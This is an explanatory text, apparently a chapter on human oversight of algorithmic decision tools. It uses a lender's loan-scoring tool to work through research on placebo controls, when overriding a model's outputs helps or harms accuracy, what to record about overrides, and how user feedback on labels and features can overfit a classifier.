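| Expectations: people expect the control to improve the feed, and see the result in that light | People who use the slider feel more in control, and so more satisfied | Both increased slightly, with the working slider and the placebo |
| Clicking: people have learned to find clicking rewarding | Even the swap button raises satisfaction | No increase of any practical size |
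| Sovereignty: people like having the option | The slider raises satisfaction among people who never touch it | No increase in satisfaction |
| Randomness: a shuffled feed is more varied, and so better | A shuffled feed with no setting raises satisfaction | No increase of any practical size |

The expectations account fits the results best, though the evidence for it is indirect. Hsu and colleagues didn't measure expectations, because asking people about their expectations can change them. Using a placebo slider raised the estimated chance of feeling in control from 8% to 12%, but only 28% of the people who had one used it, and they may have differed from the rest in ways the statistical adjustments missed.

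Unrelated research in psychology supports the same conclusion. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) found that having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get what they wanted unless it really did make that more likely. They had expected to confirm the long-held view that choosing itself gives people an illusion of control. In the cases where the illusion did appear, some people had believed from the start that identical options were different. If that also holds for software, a placebo control works on people who already believe in it, and a vendor's promises about a setting may matter more than the setting.

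The first effect may have been so much larger because Vaccaro and colleagues showed ten posts at a time, so moving even a random slider brought up new posts. Participants in the later experiment could keep scrolling and had less need of the slider. If so, the original slider was useful even though it did not do what its label said, and people were right to prefer having it. Low use of the slider does not explain the difference. In follow-up experiments with 123 Twitter users, who browsed their own feeds, about 60% of those given a placebo slider used it, and the effects on satisfaction were still small.

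### Controls on real platforms

A common problem on real platforms is that a control does less than people think. Hsu and colleagues recount that Facebook offered settings to restrict data to "Friends Only" but still shared the data with outside apps that those friends used, which led to a $5 billion settlement. In another case they cite, Facebook users wrongly thought that turning off ads based on partners' data would stop Facebook from tracking them. Such beliefs affect what people do as well as how they feel. In an earlier experiment, people with more detailed control over who could see their information chose to share more of it.

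Vaccaro and colleagues also studied how people managed their own feeds outside the laboratory. Using the platforms' controls had little effect on satisfaction, and people often turned to improvised methods, such as scrolling quickly past what they didn't want. Satisfaction alone doesn't show whether the controls worked. Testing that requires comparing the recommendations with and without the controls.

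People can also prefer a design that affects them less. In *Am I in Control?*, Monge Roffarello and De Luca (2026) tested changes to TikTok's feed that might strengthen users' sense of agency. Participants liked paginated scrolling best, although its measured effects were subtler than those of the alternative.

### When correcting a system lowers trust

Research on human teams suggests that people trust a leader more when the leader considers their input and less when the leader ignores it. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, expected that people would likewise trust an AI system more if their corrections seemed to improve it.

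Researchers told 153 participants that they were reviewing an AI system that draws boxes around human faces in photographs, but the researchers had prepared all the boxes by hand. Each participant saw three rounds of 30 images, and 18 of the 90 images contained an error. For some participants, the system's accuracy rose from 70% in the first round to 90% in the third. For others, it fell from 90% to 70% or stayed at 80% throughout. One group only marked each image as right or wrong. The other group also deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones, and believed that the system would learn from these corrections between rounds.

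The people who corrected the boxes trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, whether its accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same. Participants whose system improved rated the change more favourably than the others did, so the lower trust wasn't simply a failure to notice the change.

Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that fixing an error makes it more memorable. Participants could approve a correct image at a glance but had to spend time on a wrong one, so the wrong ones may have stood out more afterwards. People may also have resented the work. Lower trust can itself cause harm. The researchers mention train operators who switched off automatic alarms they distrusted, after which accidents increased.

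Among the people who corrected boxes, those who saw accuracy rise agreed more strongly that the system was using their feedback correctly than those who saw accuracy stay level. The system had used none of their feedback, and the researchers had scripted the rise in advance. The participants who saw it had apparently credited it to their own corrections.

One weakness of the design was that the correcting group both did more work and believed the system was learning. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, separated these differences. They kept the participants from the relevant earlier groups and added new ones who either corrected boxes without expecting an update or expected an update without correcting boxes. Accuracy was 80% throughout for all 107 people.

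Believing that the system was learning made no detectable difference, but correcting boxes did. Compared with people who only marked images right or wrong, people who corrected boxes thought the system had changed for the worse over time. The difference in estimated accuracy fell just short of significance, and the difference in trust was not significant. Honeycutt and colleagues still conclude that feedback on objective errors lowers trust, but their 2020 experiment provides stronger evidence for that.

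They then tried a different task, in which a system labelled textbook passages as history or computer science and listed the five words that had contributed most to its answer. Some participants gave no feedback for the system to learn from, some corrected wrong labels and rated the words, and some also made their own list of the most relevant words. Neither kind of feedback had a detectable effect on trust or estimated accuracy among 144 online workers, and a repeat with 94 students found the same. All the groups thought the system was getting better, although it was right 80% of the time in every round.

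### Explanations without a way to respond

Some tools explain their outputs but give people no way to dispute them. In *No Explainability without Accountability*, Smith-Renner and colleagues (2020) ran two experiments, one with a weaker model and one with a better model. They varied whether people saw explanations and whether they could give feedback. With the weaker model, people were frustrated when they got explanations but couldn't give feedback. With the better model, the results suggested that designers should not ask for detailed feedback unless they also provide an explanation.

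This could happen at the lender. An officer who reads that the tool rejected a fruit picker because of a winter without income can see what is wrong with the reasoning but can't do anything about it. Without the explanation, the officer might have assumed that the tool had information they didn't.

Smith-Renner and colleagues also found that people expected the model to improve whether or not they had given it feedback. This seems to contradict Reich and colleagues, whose participants assumed that algorithms could not learn, but the settings were different. Reich's participants were deciding whether to take an algorithm's advice, while Smith-Renner's were already working with a machine-learning model and looking at its flaws. Users can't safely assume either that a model will improve or that it can't learn.

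### Why the findings differ

Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to how subjective the feedback is. In their account, people correcting the position of a face are fixing a faulty system's mistakes, because there is one right answer. People can disagree about which words in a passage are most relevant, so giving feedback on those brings the system closer to their own way of thinking. The researchers acknowledge that they did not vary subjectivity on its own. The text system also gave reasons for its answers, while the image system did not.

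Their own data raise another problem. Some participants corrected labels for whether a passage came from a history textbook, which is an objective matter, without making their own word lists. They had to fix plain errors, yet their trust didn't fall measurably. The account also fits the forecasting experiments badly. Honeycutt and colleagues class the work of Dietvorst and colleagues among studies of subjective feedback, but those experiments involved forecasting students' ranks on a maths test, which are as objective as the position of a face.

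A better distinction may be whether people can see the error when they correct it. People adjusting a forecast don't yet know the right answer, so the adjustment feels like an improvement and the model's mistake stays hidden. Someone redrawing a box around a face can see the mistake. Effort may matter too, since changing a number takes less work than drawing boxes, and fixing a label takes only a click. Participants in the image experiments also had to correct every error they found, whereas forecasters could leave the model's number unchanged. No experiment has yet varied these factors one at a time.

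The studies also measured different things. Dietvorst and Bohlen counted how many people chose a model over their own judgement, mostly before they had used it. Honeycutt asked people to rate a system they had just spent about 15 minutes checking and could not opt out of using. A person could easily choose an adjustable model and then think less of it after fixing its errors.

A lender's tool could produce both effects in the same loan officer. Fixing obvious errors, such as a mistyped income, several times a day might make the tool seem worse than it is. Changing a score from 0.74 to 0.80 is more like adjusting a forecast, because the lender won't learn for months or years whether the applicant repays. Officers who can adjust scores may use the tool more readily and like it better, even if their changes make the scores less accurate. Nobody has tested this in lending, but the possibility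 gives the lender a reason to record separately how often officers use the tool, how accurate they think it is, and how accurate it is.

Surveys can still be useful if they ask about something other than satisfaction. Hsu and colleagues suggest that auditors ask people why they use a feature and how they think it works, then compare the answers with what the feature does. The lender could ask officers what they expect to happen after they click "wrong recommendation". If most of them expect the tool to treat the next such applicant differently, but the vendor only stores the clicks, the button is misleading them even if they like having it.

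## Deciding when to override a single output

Suppose a reviewer at the lender checks 100 of the tool's recommendations, ten of which are wrong. The reviewer overrides 15 of them. Six of those overrides correct errors, and the other nine turn correct recommendations into wrong decisions. The lender ends up with 90 + 6 − 9 = 87 correct decisions, three fewer than if the reviewer had left the tool alone, even though the reviewer caught 60% of its errors.

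### The break-even rule

In a yes-or-no task, reversing a wrong output makes it right and reversing a right output makes it wrong. If a reviewer overrides n outputs, and a share p of those were wrong, the number of correct decisions changes by

np − n(1 − p) = n(2p − 1)

This is positive only if p is more than one half. The reviewer's p was 6/15, or 40%. The formula doesn't include the share of all errors caught.

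A reviewer must be more confident that an output is wrong when there are more than two possible outputs, because the replacement can also be wrong. If the replacement for a wrong output is right with probability q, overriding helps only when p, the probability that the original output is wrong, is more than 1/(1 + q). If q is one half, more than two-thirds of the overridden outputs must have been wrong for overriding to help.

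When the tool is good, it is hard for overrides to be right even half the time. Suppose loan officers working alone are right in 80 of 100 cases, the tool is right in 90, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree with the tool in 26 cases, and the tool will be right in 18 of those. An officer who overrides the tool at every disagreement will therefore be right in only 31% of the overrides and will lower the lender's accuracy from 90% to 80%. To do better, the officer needs some reason to think that a particular case is one of the eight where the tool is wrong and the officer is right.

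Overriding becomes harder to do well as the tool improves, so a habit of overriding that helped with an older model may do harm with a more accurate one. If a tool is 90% accurate, a reviewer who catches 60% of its errors corrects six outputs per 100 cases, and improves overall accuracy only if they spoil fewer than six correct ones. If the tool's accuracy rises to 98%, the same reviewer catches only 1.2 errors per 100 cases and must spoil fewer correct outputs than that to improve on the tool.

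### When one error costs more than the other

Suppose the lender earns 1,000 when an applicant repays and loses 4,000 when one defaults. (With these amounts, a threshold of 0.8 makes sense, because an applicant with an 80% chance of repaying brings in nothing on average.) An override now pays if

p × (gain from fixing an error) > (1 − p) × (loss from spoiling a correct output)

or, rearranged, if p is more than loss/(loss + gain). An officer who approves applicants the tool would reject gains 1,000 or loses 4,000 each time, so more than 80% of those overrides must be right. An officer who rejects applicants the tool would approve saves 4,000 or forgoes 1,000, and needs to be right only 20% of the time.

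If all 15 of the reviewer's overrides turned approvals into rejections, the lender gains 6 × 4,000 − 9 × 1,000 = 15,000. If they all turned rejections into approvals, it loses 30,000. Accuracy is 87% either way. Both amounts count only the lender's money, so they understate the harm of a mistaken rejection by leaving out what the applicant loses.

### People and AI together, on average

Experiments that test people alone, AI alone and the two together show how often human judgement improves on a tool. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and combine experiments on generative AI. By October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers. People did better with AI than without it, by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 results where researchers had also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever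 was better, by 0.35 standard deviations. The agents may have made mistakes in selecting and reading papers, since people checked only 30 papers at each stage.

The same team had found a similar pattern in an earlier analysis done by hand, mostly of older kinds of AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments and found that humans and AI together performed, on average, 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so these results are closely relevant to overriding.

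Much depended on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by an average of 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's own. One research team used the same interface and participant pool, and equally accurate AI, for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%.

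Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. If so, loan officers who are right 80% of the time should expect their overrides to worsen the results of a tool that is right 90% of the time, unless they have information about the applicant that the tool lacks.

### Information the model lacks

In the psychologist Paul Meehl's classic 1954 example, a statistical model predicts whether somebody will go to the cinema, but anyone who knows that the person has just broken a leg should ignore the prediction. Feddersen (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, adds that the model must not already include the fact, because otherwise whoever overrides the prediction counts it twice. The fruit picker's spring contract meets this condition because the lender's model has no feature for contracts, but the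 picker's debts do not because the model has already counted them.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a randomised trial in child protection, shows what professionals can do with such information. The trial involved 4,681 children and teams of social workers in a US county who decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For randomly selected families, the teams could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted, from past records, the child's risk of entering foster care. The score did not include the current allegation, which the workers could see, and they were free to ignore the score.

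Children whose families had a score available later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury. The teams made better choices about which families to investigate, without investigating more families overall or more of the high-scoring ones. When a score was available, investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% when it wasn't. Notes from the discussions suggest that the score directed workers' attention to things it didn't cover, such as recent changes in the family.

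Grimon and Mills could not legally test a policy of deciding by score alone, so they estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the score, children did slightly better when workers chose how to use it, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. This is fairly good evidence that the workers' discretion did no harm, and weaker evidence that it led to better outcomes than following the score alone.

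According to *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, a survey of papers in the journal *Management Science*, Wang and others (2025) ran a field experiment in which people and an algorithm evaluated loan applications together. They tried four arrangements, varying how much information the decision required and whether people saw the algorithm's reasons. In all four, people and the algorithm together did better than either alone. The benefit was greater when people used inconsistencies in the algorithm's output as a cue to override it.

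Some people use extra information much better than others. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a study of 62 judges, some of whom made better decisions than the algorithm recommended. Giving a model more information about the cases helped it predict these judges' decisions but made it worse at predicting the less successful judges' decisions. The better judges had apparently picked out the relevant information, though the sample was small.

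A common mistake is to give one's own view the same weight every time. In three experiments on predicting demand, summarised in the same *Management Science* survey, Balakrishnan and others (2025) found that people tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's in fixed proportions. Someone who always picks the midpoint adjusts the algorithm's prediction too little after learning that a big customer has cancelled, and too much when they have no new information. Telling people which inputs the algorithm used reduced the problem. The lender could show officers a list of these inputs next to the override button.

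### Faults in the data

A person may also notice that a tool is using wrong information, as the loan officer did with the mistyped income. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied this in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a tool scored calls to the county's child-protection hotline from 1 to 20. The study was possible because a technical fault had, for a time, fed the tool some wrong inputs, often zeros in place of real records. The researchers recalculated the scores for 11,802 referrals and compared them with the ones that call screeners had seen.

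The highest-risk cases carried a "mandatory" label, and screeners needed a supervisor's approval to turn one down. Screeners sent 66% of labelled cases for investigation, but only 57% of those labelled by mistake. They did better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation when the correct score was higher, and about 30% otherwise. Among the families investigated in that range, more than half of those whose scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others.

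The screeners could hear the allegation and look up the original records, and they had learned the job before the county introduced the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether people who had always worked with a score would do as well. The study also compares the screeners' decisions with what the model would have predicted from correct inputs, which is not the ground truth. Some of the wrongly labelled cases may have deserved an investigation anyway.

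### The size and direction of a change

When the output is a number, a person can change it in the right direction and still make it worse. Suppose a tool forecasts sales of 100 and the shop sells 110. Any revised forecast between 100 and 120 is an improvement, but 125 is worse than no change. An adjustment helps only if it goes the right way and is less than twice the original error.

Many companies have staff adjust sales forecasts that software produces. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies and found that adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of them. Large adjustments tended to help more than small ones, which often did harm. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones.

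An earlier working paper from the same project, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), shows how often people at three manufacturers and one retailer adjusted forecasts in the right direction. A "large" adjustment is one above the median size for adjustments in the same direction at the same company.

| Adjustment | Right direction, manufacturers | Right direction, retailer |
|---|---|---|
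| Small, upward | 55% | 36% |
| Large, upward | 74% | 61% |
| Small, downward | 63% | 77% |
| Large, downward | 79% | 82% |

At the retailer, upward adjustments raised the median error from 21% to 43%, while downward ones reduced it from 25% to 21%. At the manufacturers, upward adjustments reduced the median error from 20% to 18%, and downward ones reduced it from 21% to 16%. But a few very bad upward adjustments there raised the average error from 29% to 40%.

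Fildes and colleagues think that forecasters were too optimistic about sales, and that they made larger changes when they had reliable information, such as news of a big promotion, than when they had only a hunch. People also see patterns in random ups and downs, as Feddersen notes, and adjust forecasts to fit them. Some of the useful adjustments may have only made up for poor software. At the retailer, the previous week's sales were a more accurate forecast than either the software's forecasts or the adjusted ones.

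The size of an adjustment is a less reliable guide when a score feeds into a yes-or-no decision. An officer who raises an applicant's score from 0.78 to 0.81 makes a tiny adjustment, but it changes a rejection into an approval. If the only reason is to get the applicant over the threshold, the officer is probably acting on a hunch.

### Blocking the overrides most likely to fail

Good and bad overrides can cancel out, leaving no effect on average. At the online fashion retailer Zalando, software sets discounts and managers can increase them. In *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) tested these overrides by blocking some at random without telling the managers.

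The first experiment lasted 15 days and included only the half of the overrides that ranked lowest in the company's own forecasts. Blocking them cut sales by 65% but raised profit by 237%. The second lasted 13 days, covered about 650,000 products in eight countries, and blocked overrides regardless of rank. This had no significant effect on profit overall, but blocking the overrides that ranked above the median reduced profit, so the managers had been adding value with those.

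One weakness of the managers' overrides was that they set the same discount in every country, while the software set a different one for each. The experiments suggest that a company can predict which overrides will fail and block only those. But such a filter relies on the company's forecasts, so it might also block a manager who has spotted a trend the forecasts miss. Two weeks is also a short test in fashion, where a retailer may later have to sell leftover stock at a bigger discount.

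Car-parts retailers have had mixed results too. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, found that merchants' overrides of a decision tool reduced profitability by 5.77%, although they increased it for products whose sales were still growing. In a later experiment, which the *Management Science* survey also summarises, Kesavan and others (2025) let people adjust the forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm, and profits rose by 4.92%. The gains were largest for products with high margins, little sales history or large suppliers. It may be safer for people to give the software a missing fact than to override its output, although the experiments also differed in other ways.

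In FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*, Choi, Forker and colleagues describe a less encouraging case, in which managers at a car-parts retailer overrode 48% of a model's recommendations about which products to stock. In 38% of all decisions, they overrode the model when they probably shouldn't have, which would mean that only about one override in five was justified, far below the break-even point. Managers did better with new products and unpredictable demand.

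### Feedback on past overrides

People can't learn which overrides to stop making if they never find out how their overrides turned out. The *Management Science* survey describes an online hiring experiment in which Dargnies and others (2024) showed managers how well they had chosen candidates. The share who then left the decision to an algorithm rose from 34% to 50%.

Feedback doesn't always work. In a 1995 experiment by Lim and O'Connor, which Fildes and colleagues recount, people kept making harmful adjustments even while a display showed that these were reducing accuracy and costing them money. Feddersen showed people how a sales forecast was built from a trend, weekly and yearly cycles, and special events. This reduced harmful adjustments, but letting people adjust each part separately led to the worst adjustments. People were happiest with the version that didn't show them the parts.

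Companies often measure success by how closely staff follow a tool. At the clothing chain Zara, small changes to the information on screen made managers follow price recommendations more often, according to the UCLA Anderson Review. This improves decisions only if the overrides they gave up were mostly bad. If a manager's overrides are right 70% of the time and both kinds of error are equally harmful, the manager has no reason to override less often.

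### Accountability and exceptional cases

A lender may want officers to be able to override the tool even if overrides lower average accuracy. Someone has to answer to the applicant, and officers may use the tool more readily if they can change its output. The tool may also fail in ways its test cases never revealed. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, mention pricing algorithms that offered a textbook for $23 million and thousands of products for £0.01 each. The £0.01 prices cost some small vendors up to £100,000. Anyone checking these prices would have seen that they were wrong.

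Average accuracy can understate the value of such a check. Suppose that each ordinary wrong decision costs the lender 1,000, so the reviewer who lowers accuracy from 90% to 87% costs it 30 per application. Suppose also that one recommendation in 10,000 contains a misplaced decimal point that would cost 500,000, and that the reviewer always catches it. Catching these errors adds only 0.01 percentage points to accuracy but saves an average of 50 per application, so the review is worthwhile.

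But this justifies catching the misplaced decimal point, not overriding the nine correct recommendations. The lender could let officers stop any output that looks absurd, but require them to name a specific fact before they reverse an ordinary one.

An override isn't necessarily an error, because it may serve a goal that the model's prediction doesn't cover. The child-protection score predicted foster care, but the social workers also had to follow legal rules and judge whether another visit would help. Grimon and Mills estimate that following the score alone would have meant investigating more Hispanic and low-income families, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm for them.

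But other goals can make decisions worse. At the car-parts retailer that Choi and colleagues studied, some stores belonged to independent owners who were reluctant to tie up cash in stock. For those stores, 37% of managers' overrides of the model were to stock less, compared with 7% for company-owned stores. Those decisions tended to be worse, because the products would probably have sold. An auditor therefore needs to know whose interests an override served.

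### What to record

The lender can measure the value of overrides only if it records each one, and the officer's reason for it, at the time. If it asks officers for their reasons months later, when some of the loans have gone bad, hindsight could distort their answers.

| What to record | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| The tool's inputs, score, recommendation and version | To tell a bad prediction from a bad input |
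| The officer's decision, and the size and direction of any change to a score | To compare large changes with small ones, and approvals with rejections |
| The main reason: missing fact, wrong input, law or policy, or a different judgement | To calculate p separately for each reason |
| The evidence, such as a contract or payslip | To check whether the model had already counted it |
| Who made the override, and who requested or approved it | To find differences in skill and signs of outside pressure |
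| The likely cost of each kind of error | To set the break-even point |
| The eventual outcome and its date | To find out whether the tool was wrong |

The lender should record the outcome in a separate field, because the officer's decision is not the ground truth. This distinction also matters if the lender later uses overrides as training labels. The lender should keep the same records for cases that officers reviewed and left unchanged, because otherwise it can't tell how many errors they missed.

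A few overrides give little evidence of how often overrides are right. If six of 15 were right, the long-run rate could plausibly be from 16% to 68%. Estimating that rate to within about ten percentage points takes around 100 overrides with known outcomes, and more if the lender wants a separate figure for each reason for overriding.

Some outcomes can't be observed, such as whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. To get around this, a lender could use Zalando's method and have officers record each override before it takes effect, then follow the tool's recommendation anyway in a small random share of cases. These should be limited to small loans where either decision would be lawful. Overrides that correct a clear data error or follow a legal duty should always take effect.

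## Feedback on labels, features and training data

An override corrects one decision, but to stop the model from repeating the mistake, somebody usually has to change what it learns from. A user can relabel cases or choose which features and records the model trains on. Relabelling one case usually shifts some predictions slightly, but deleting a feature or a block of records can change predictions for people the user never had in mind.

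### How one new label changes a text classifier

Suppose the lender also has a small model that estimates the chance that a borrower's email is about financial hardship, so that staff can answer those emails first. It works like the loan model, but its features are words.

One email contains "lost", "job" and "payment", which have weights of 0.2, −0.4 and 0.3, and the starting value b is −0.5. The total is −0.4 and the score 0.40, which is below the threshold of 0.5, so the tool files the email under "other". An officer relabels it "hardship", which means the score should have been 1. A standard training rule then changes b and the weight of every word in the email:

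new weight = old weight + learning rate × (label − score)

With a learning rate of 0.5, each of them rises by 0.5 × (1 − 0.40) = 0.30. The total becomes 0.8 and the score becomes 0.69, so the tool now files the email correctly.

The correction also changes the scores of emails that nobody relabelled. A borrower writes "new job, payment sent", and the weights of "new" and "sent" are −0.3 and −0.2. The correction raises this email's score from 0.25 to 0.45, because it shares two words and the value b with the relabelled email. Training on the relabelled email a second time would raise the score to 0.57, and the tool would wrongly file the borrower's email under "hardship".

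Full retraining limits this damage, because the program fits the new label together with all the old ones. For the same reason, one label among thousands may have no visible effect. A developer can give users' corrections extra weight, but this also strengthens the side effects.

### Letting the model choose the cases

Labelling one case takes a user little effort, but training a model can take thousands of labels. In active learning, the model selects the cases for people to label. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (2025) reports a survey of language-technology researchers, the first web survey on the method since 2009. It describes the goal of active learning as creating a small but meaningful labelled dataset with as little work as possible. The survey also covered how large language models have changed the need for active learning.

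A common approach in active learning is to have people label the cases where the model is least certain. For the email classifier, they would label an email that scores 0.45 before one that scores 0.02, because the classifier is probably right about the second. According to Amershi and colleagues, active learning has reduced the number of labels needed in text classification and object recognition, where developers often pay people to label data for long periods.

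Amershi and colleagues describe an experiment by Cakmak and others in which people taught a robot by example. The robot's constant questions annoyed participants, and some lost track of what they were teaching. The researchers then tried two versions that asked less often. One asked only under certain conditions, which depended partly on how useful the person's own examples were, and the other asked only when invited. The robot learned as fast with either version as with constant questions. People preferred both versions to constant questions, and liked the second best because it left them in control.

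The labelling interface also matters. Rosenthal and Dey, as summarised by Amershi and colleagues, found that people labelled most accurately when they saw enough context and the model's prediction but not its uncertainty. In CueFlik, a tool for training image classifiers, people built better models when they could undo their labels and return to earlier versions, and they took more actions but no more time. One participant compared working without these features to typing without a backspace key.

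Active learning makes accuracy harder to measure. It selects the emails that are hardest for the model to classify, so the model's accuracy on them will be lower than on ordinary emails. The lender needs a separate random sample of emails to measure how well the classifier works. It would need one even if officers picked the emails themselves, because they may correct some kinds of error more often than others.

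### Categories that change during labelling

A label can be wrong by the user's own later standards. In the first hour, an officer might label an email about a delayed salary "other", then decide after reading 20 more like it that a delayed salary counts as hardship. The early labels fitted the category as the officer then understood it, but a model trained on all the labels learns from two definitions of hardship.

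People's idea of a category can change as they label data. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) call this "concept evolution" in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*. To find out how common it is, they had nine machine-learning experts label the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. In a talk, *Better Machine Learning Through Data*, Amershi (2016) reports that the experts gave the same label both times for 81.7% of pages on average. The change was statistically significant for six of the nine experts.

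This inconsistency limits what an accuracy figure can measure. A model that perfectly copied an average expert's first set of labels would match only about 82% of the same expert's second set. If the lender tested the model on the second set, it would count the other 18% as errors, even though the model had learned the first set perfectly.

Kulesza and colleagues proposed structured labelling, in which people sort cases into named groups inside the main categories. The officer could put the delayed salaries in their own group under "other" and later move the whole group to "hardship". In their experiments, people revised more labels and labelled more consistently with this method than with ordinary labelling, and they preferred it. An assisted version suggested groups and showed similar cases.

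When several people label the same data, their disagreements can reveal where a category is unclear. *Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017) used disagreements between crowdworkers to find ambiguous cases and group related ones, so nobody had to write detailed guidelines in advance. Park and colleagues (2024) let labellers suggest new categories as well. In an experiment with 16 people, this feedback helped machine-learning practitioners find weaknesses in their initial categories.

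The lender's loan model is less exposed to this problem, because later events show whether an applicant repaid. Its email classifier is fully exposed, because its labels depend on what officers mean by "hardship". Whenever officers change that meaning, they should relabel the earlier cases that the change affects, including those in the test set.

### Adding, removing and reweighting features

A user who keeps correcting the same mistake may want to tell the model what causes it. Amershi and colleagues describe a study in which Stumpf and others showed people paper mock-ups of an email classifier and asked for any feedback that might fix its errors. The participants made about 500 suggestions, including new features, different weights for existing features and other ways of extracting information from the text.

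Adding a feature gives the model another input, and retraining finds a weight for it. Removing a feature fixes its weight at zero, and retraining adjusts the other weights to compensate. A user who reweights a feature either sets its weight directly or gives the training program a preferred value. If an officer removes "payment" from the email classifier, scores can change even for emails that don't contain the word, because retraining changes the other weights.

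Giving feedback on features requires users to know much more than labelling does. The officer can judge a label by understanding one email, but judging a feature requires knowing how much a word adds to the information in all the other words, across thousands of emails. In 2011, Kulesza and others built a text classifier that let people ask why it had chosen a category and then change the importance of a word. They could tell it, for instance, that "job" belongs more to résumés than to news. Most participants made their classifiers significantly more accurate, but all of them ran into difficulties, including choosing among thousands of words and understanding why changing one word altered predictions for messages that seemed unrelated.

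### When editing features doesn't help

In *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) tested whether people improve a model's performance on new cases when they edit its features. They asked 25 researchers and students, all of whom had taken a machine-learning course or built models, to improve a classifier that decides whether a film review is positive or negative.

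They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the cases a model flags that really belong to the category, and recall is the share of the category's cases that the model flags. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the email classifier flags 50 emails as hardship and is right about 40 of them, but there were 80 hardship emails in all. Its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 score is about 0.62, compared with 1 for a perfect model.

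Each participant's model was trained on 400 reviews and started with about 6,460 features, each a word or short phrase. Participants saw 56 of the most informative words, one at a time, with examples of how reviewers had used them. For each word, the program trained one model with it and one without, and showed the participant how both performed on a development set of 100 other reviews. The participant then kept or removed the word, and the next comparison started from the updated model. Wu and colleagues held back a test set of 2,500 reviews that played no part in these choices.

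| Reviews used for scoring | Average F1 before editing | Average F1 after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Development set, whose scores participants saw | 0.767 | 0.807 |
| Test set, whose scores they did not see | 0.774 | 0.763 |

The model's scores improved on the participants' screens, but its F1 on the test set fell by 0.011 on average. This drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.23), and the confidence interval included zero. The evidence of harm may be stronger than that suggests, because Wu and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.019. With 25 participants, that would put the average almost three standard errors below zero, which is hard to reconcile with their interval.

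Some participants did improve their models on the test set, but Wu and colleagues could not find what distinguished them from the others. Even in successful sessions, test scores went up and down from one word to the next. The researchers suspect that luck explains most of the differences.

### Why local fixes overfit

A model overfits when it learns chance patterns in its training data and so does worse on new data. A person can cause the same problem by choosing edits based on how they affect a few visible cases.

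Suppose that, across all film reviews, removing a certain word corrects as many classifications as it makes wrong. Among 100 particular reviews, it might happen to correct four and make one wrong. A participant sees the score rise and leaves the word out. Removing another equally unimportant word happens to lower the score, so the participant keeps that word. After dozens of such choices, the model fits those 100 reviews better but does no better on other reviews, or does worse on them if some of the removed words carried useful information.

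In the experiment, the scores with and without a word typically differed by 0.04 or 0.05. One feature among thousands is unlikely to matter that much, so most of the difference was probably due to chance. The participants rated the score's importance at 1.96 out of 5, compared with 4.24 for their own knowledge of the word, and followed the score in only about 30 of their 56 choices. Even that slight tendency to follow it may have been enough to raise the development score.

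Relying on their own knowledge didn't protect the practitioners from mistakes. A person can know that "great" is a positive word without knowing how much it adds to a model that already uses "excellent", "loved" and thousands of others. In a separate experiment, Wu and colleagues asked 100 online workers to judge words shown with invented scores. The workers gave a word's meaning about three times as much weight as its score, much as the practitioners did.

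### More data, less benefit from editing

Wu and colleagues simulated users in 97,200 runs to test how general the problem is, since 25 people editing one kind of model couldn't show that. They varied the training method, the kind of edit and how far the simulated user relied on the score or on the word's meaning. The text came from three collections: film reviews, Twitter posts, and emails that were either spam or genuine. Each simulated user kept editing until 1,000 changes in a row failed to meet that user's criterion.

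Editing had no detectable average effect under any of the three ways of deciding. The results depended more on how much data the model had. The sample sizes below include the development set, which was a fifth of each sample.

| Examples in the sample | Average effect of editing on test F1 | Standard deviation of the change |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | Small gain | 0.019 |
| 1,000 | No detectable change | 0.013 |
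| 5,000 | Small loss | 0.009 |

With few examples, a model can't learn reliably which words matter, and a person's general knowledge of the language can fill some of the gaps. With 5,000 examples, the model has already learned most of what the person could add, so removing a word is more likely to remove useful information. Sample size also affected the final F1 score more than editing did. Wu and colleagues conclude that labelling more examples may be a better use of people's time than editing individual words.

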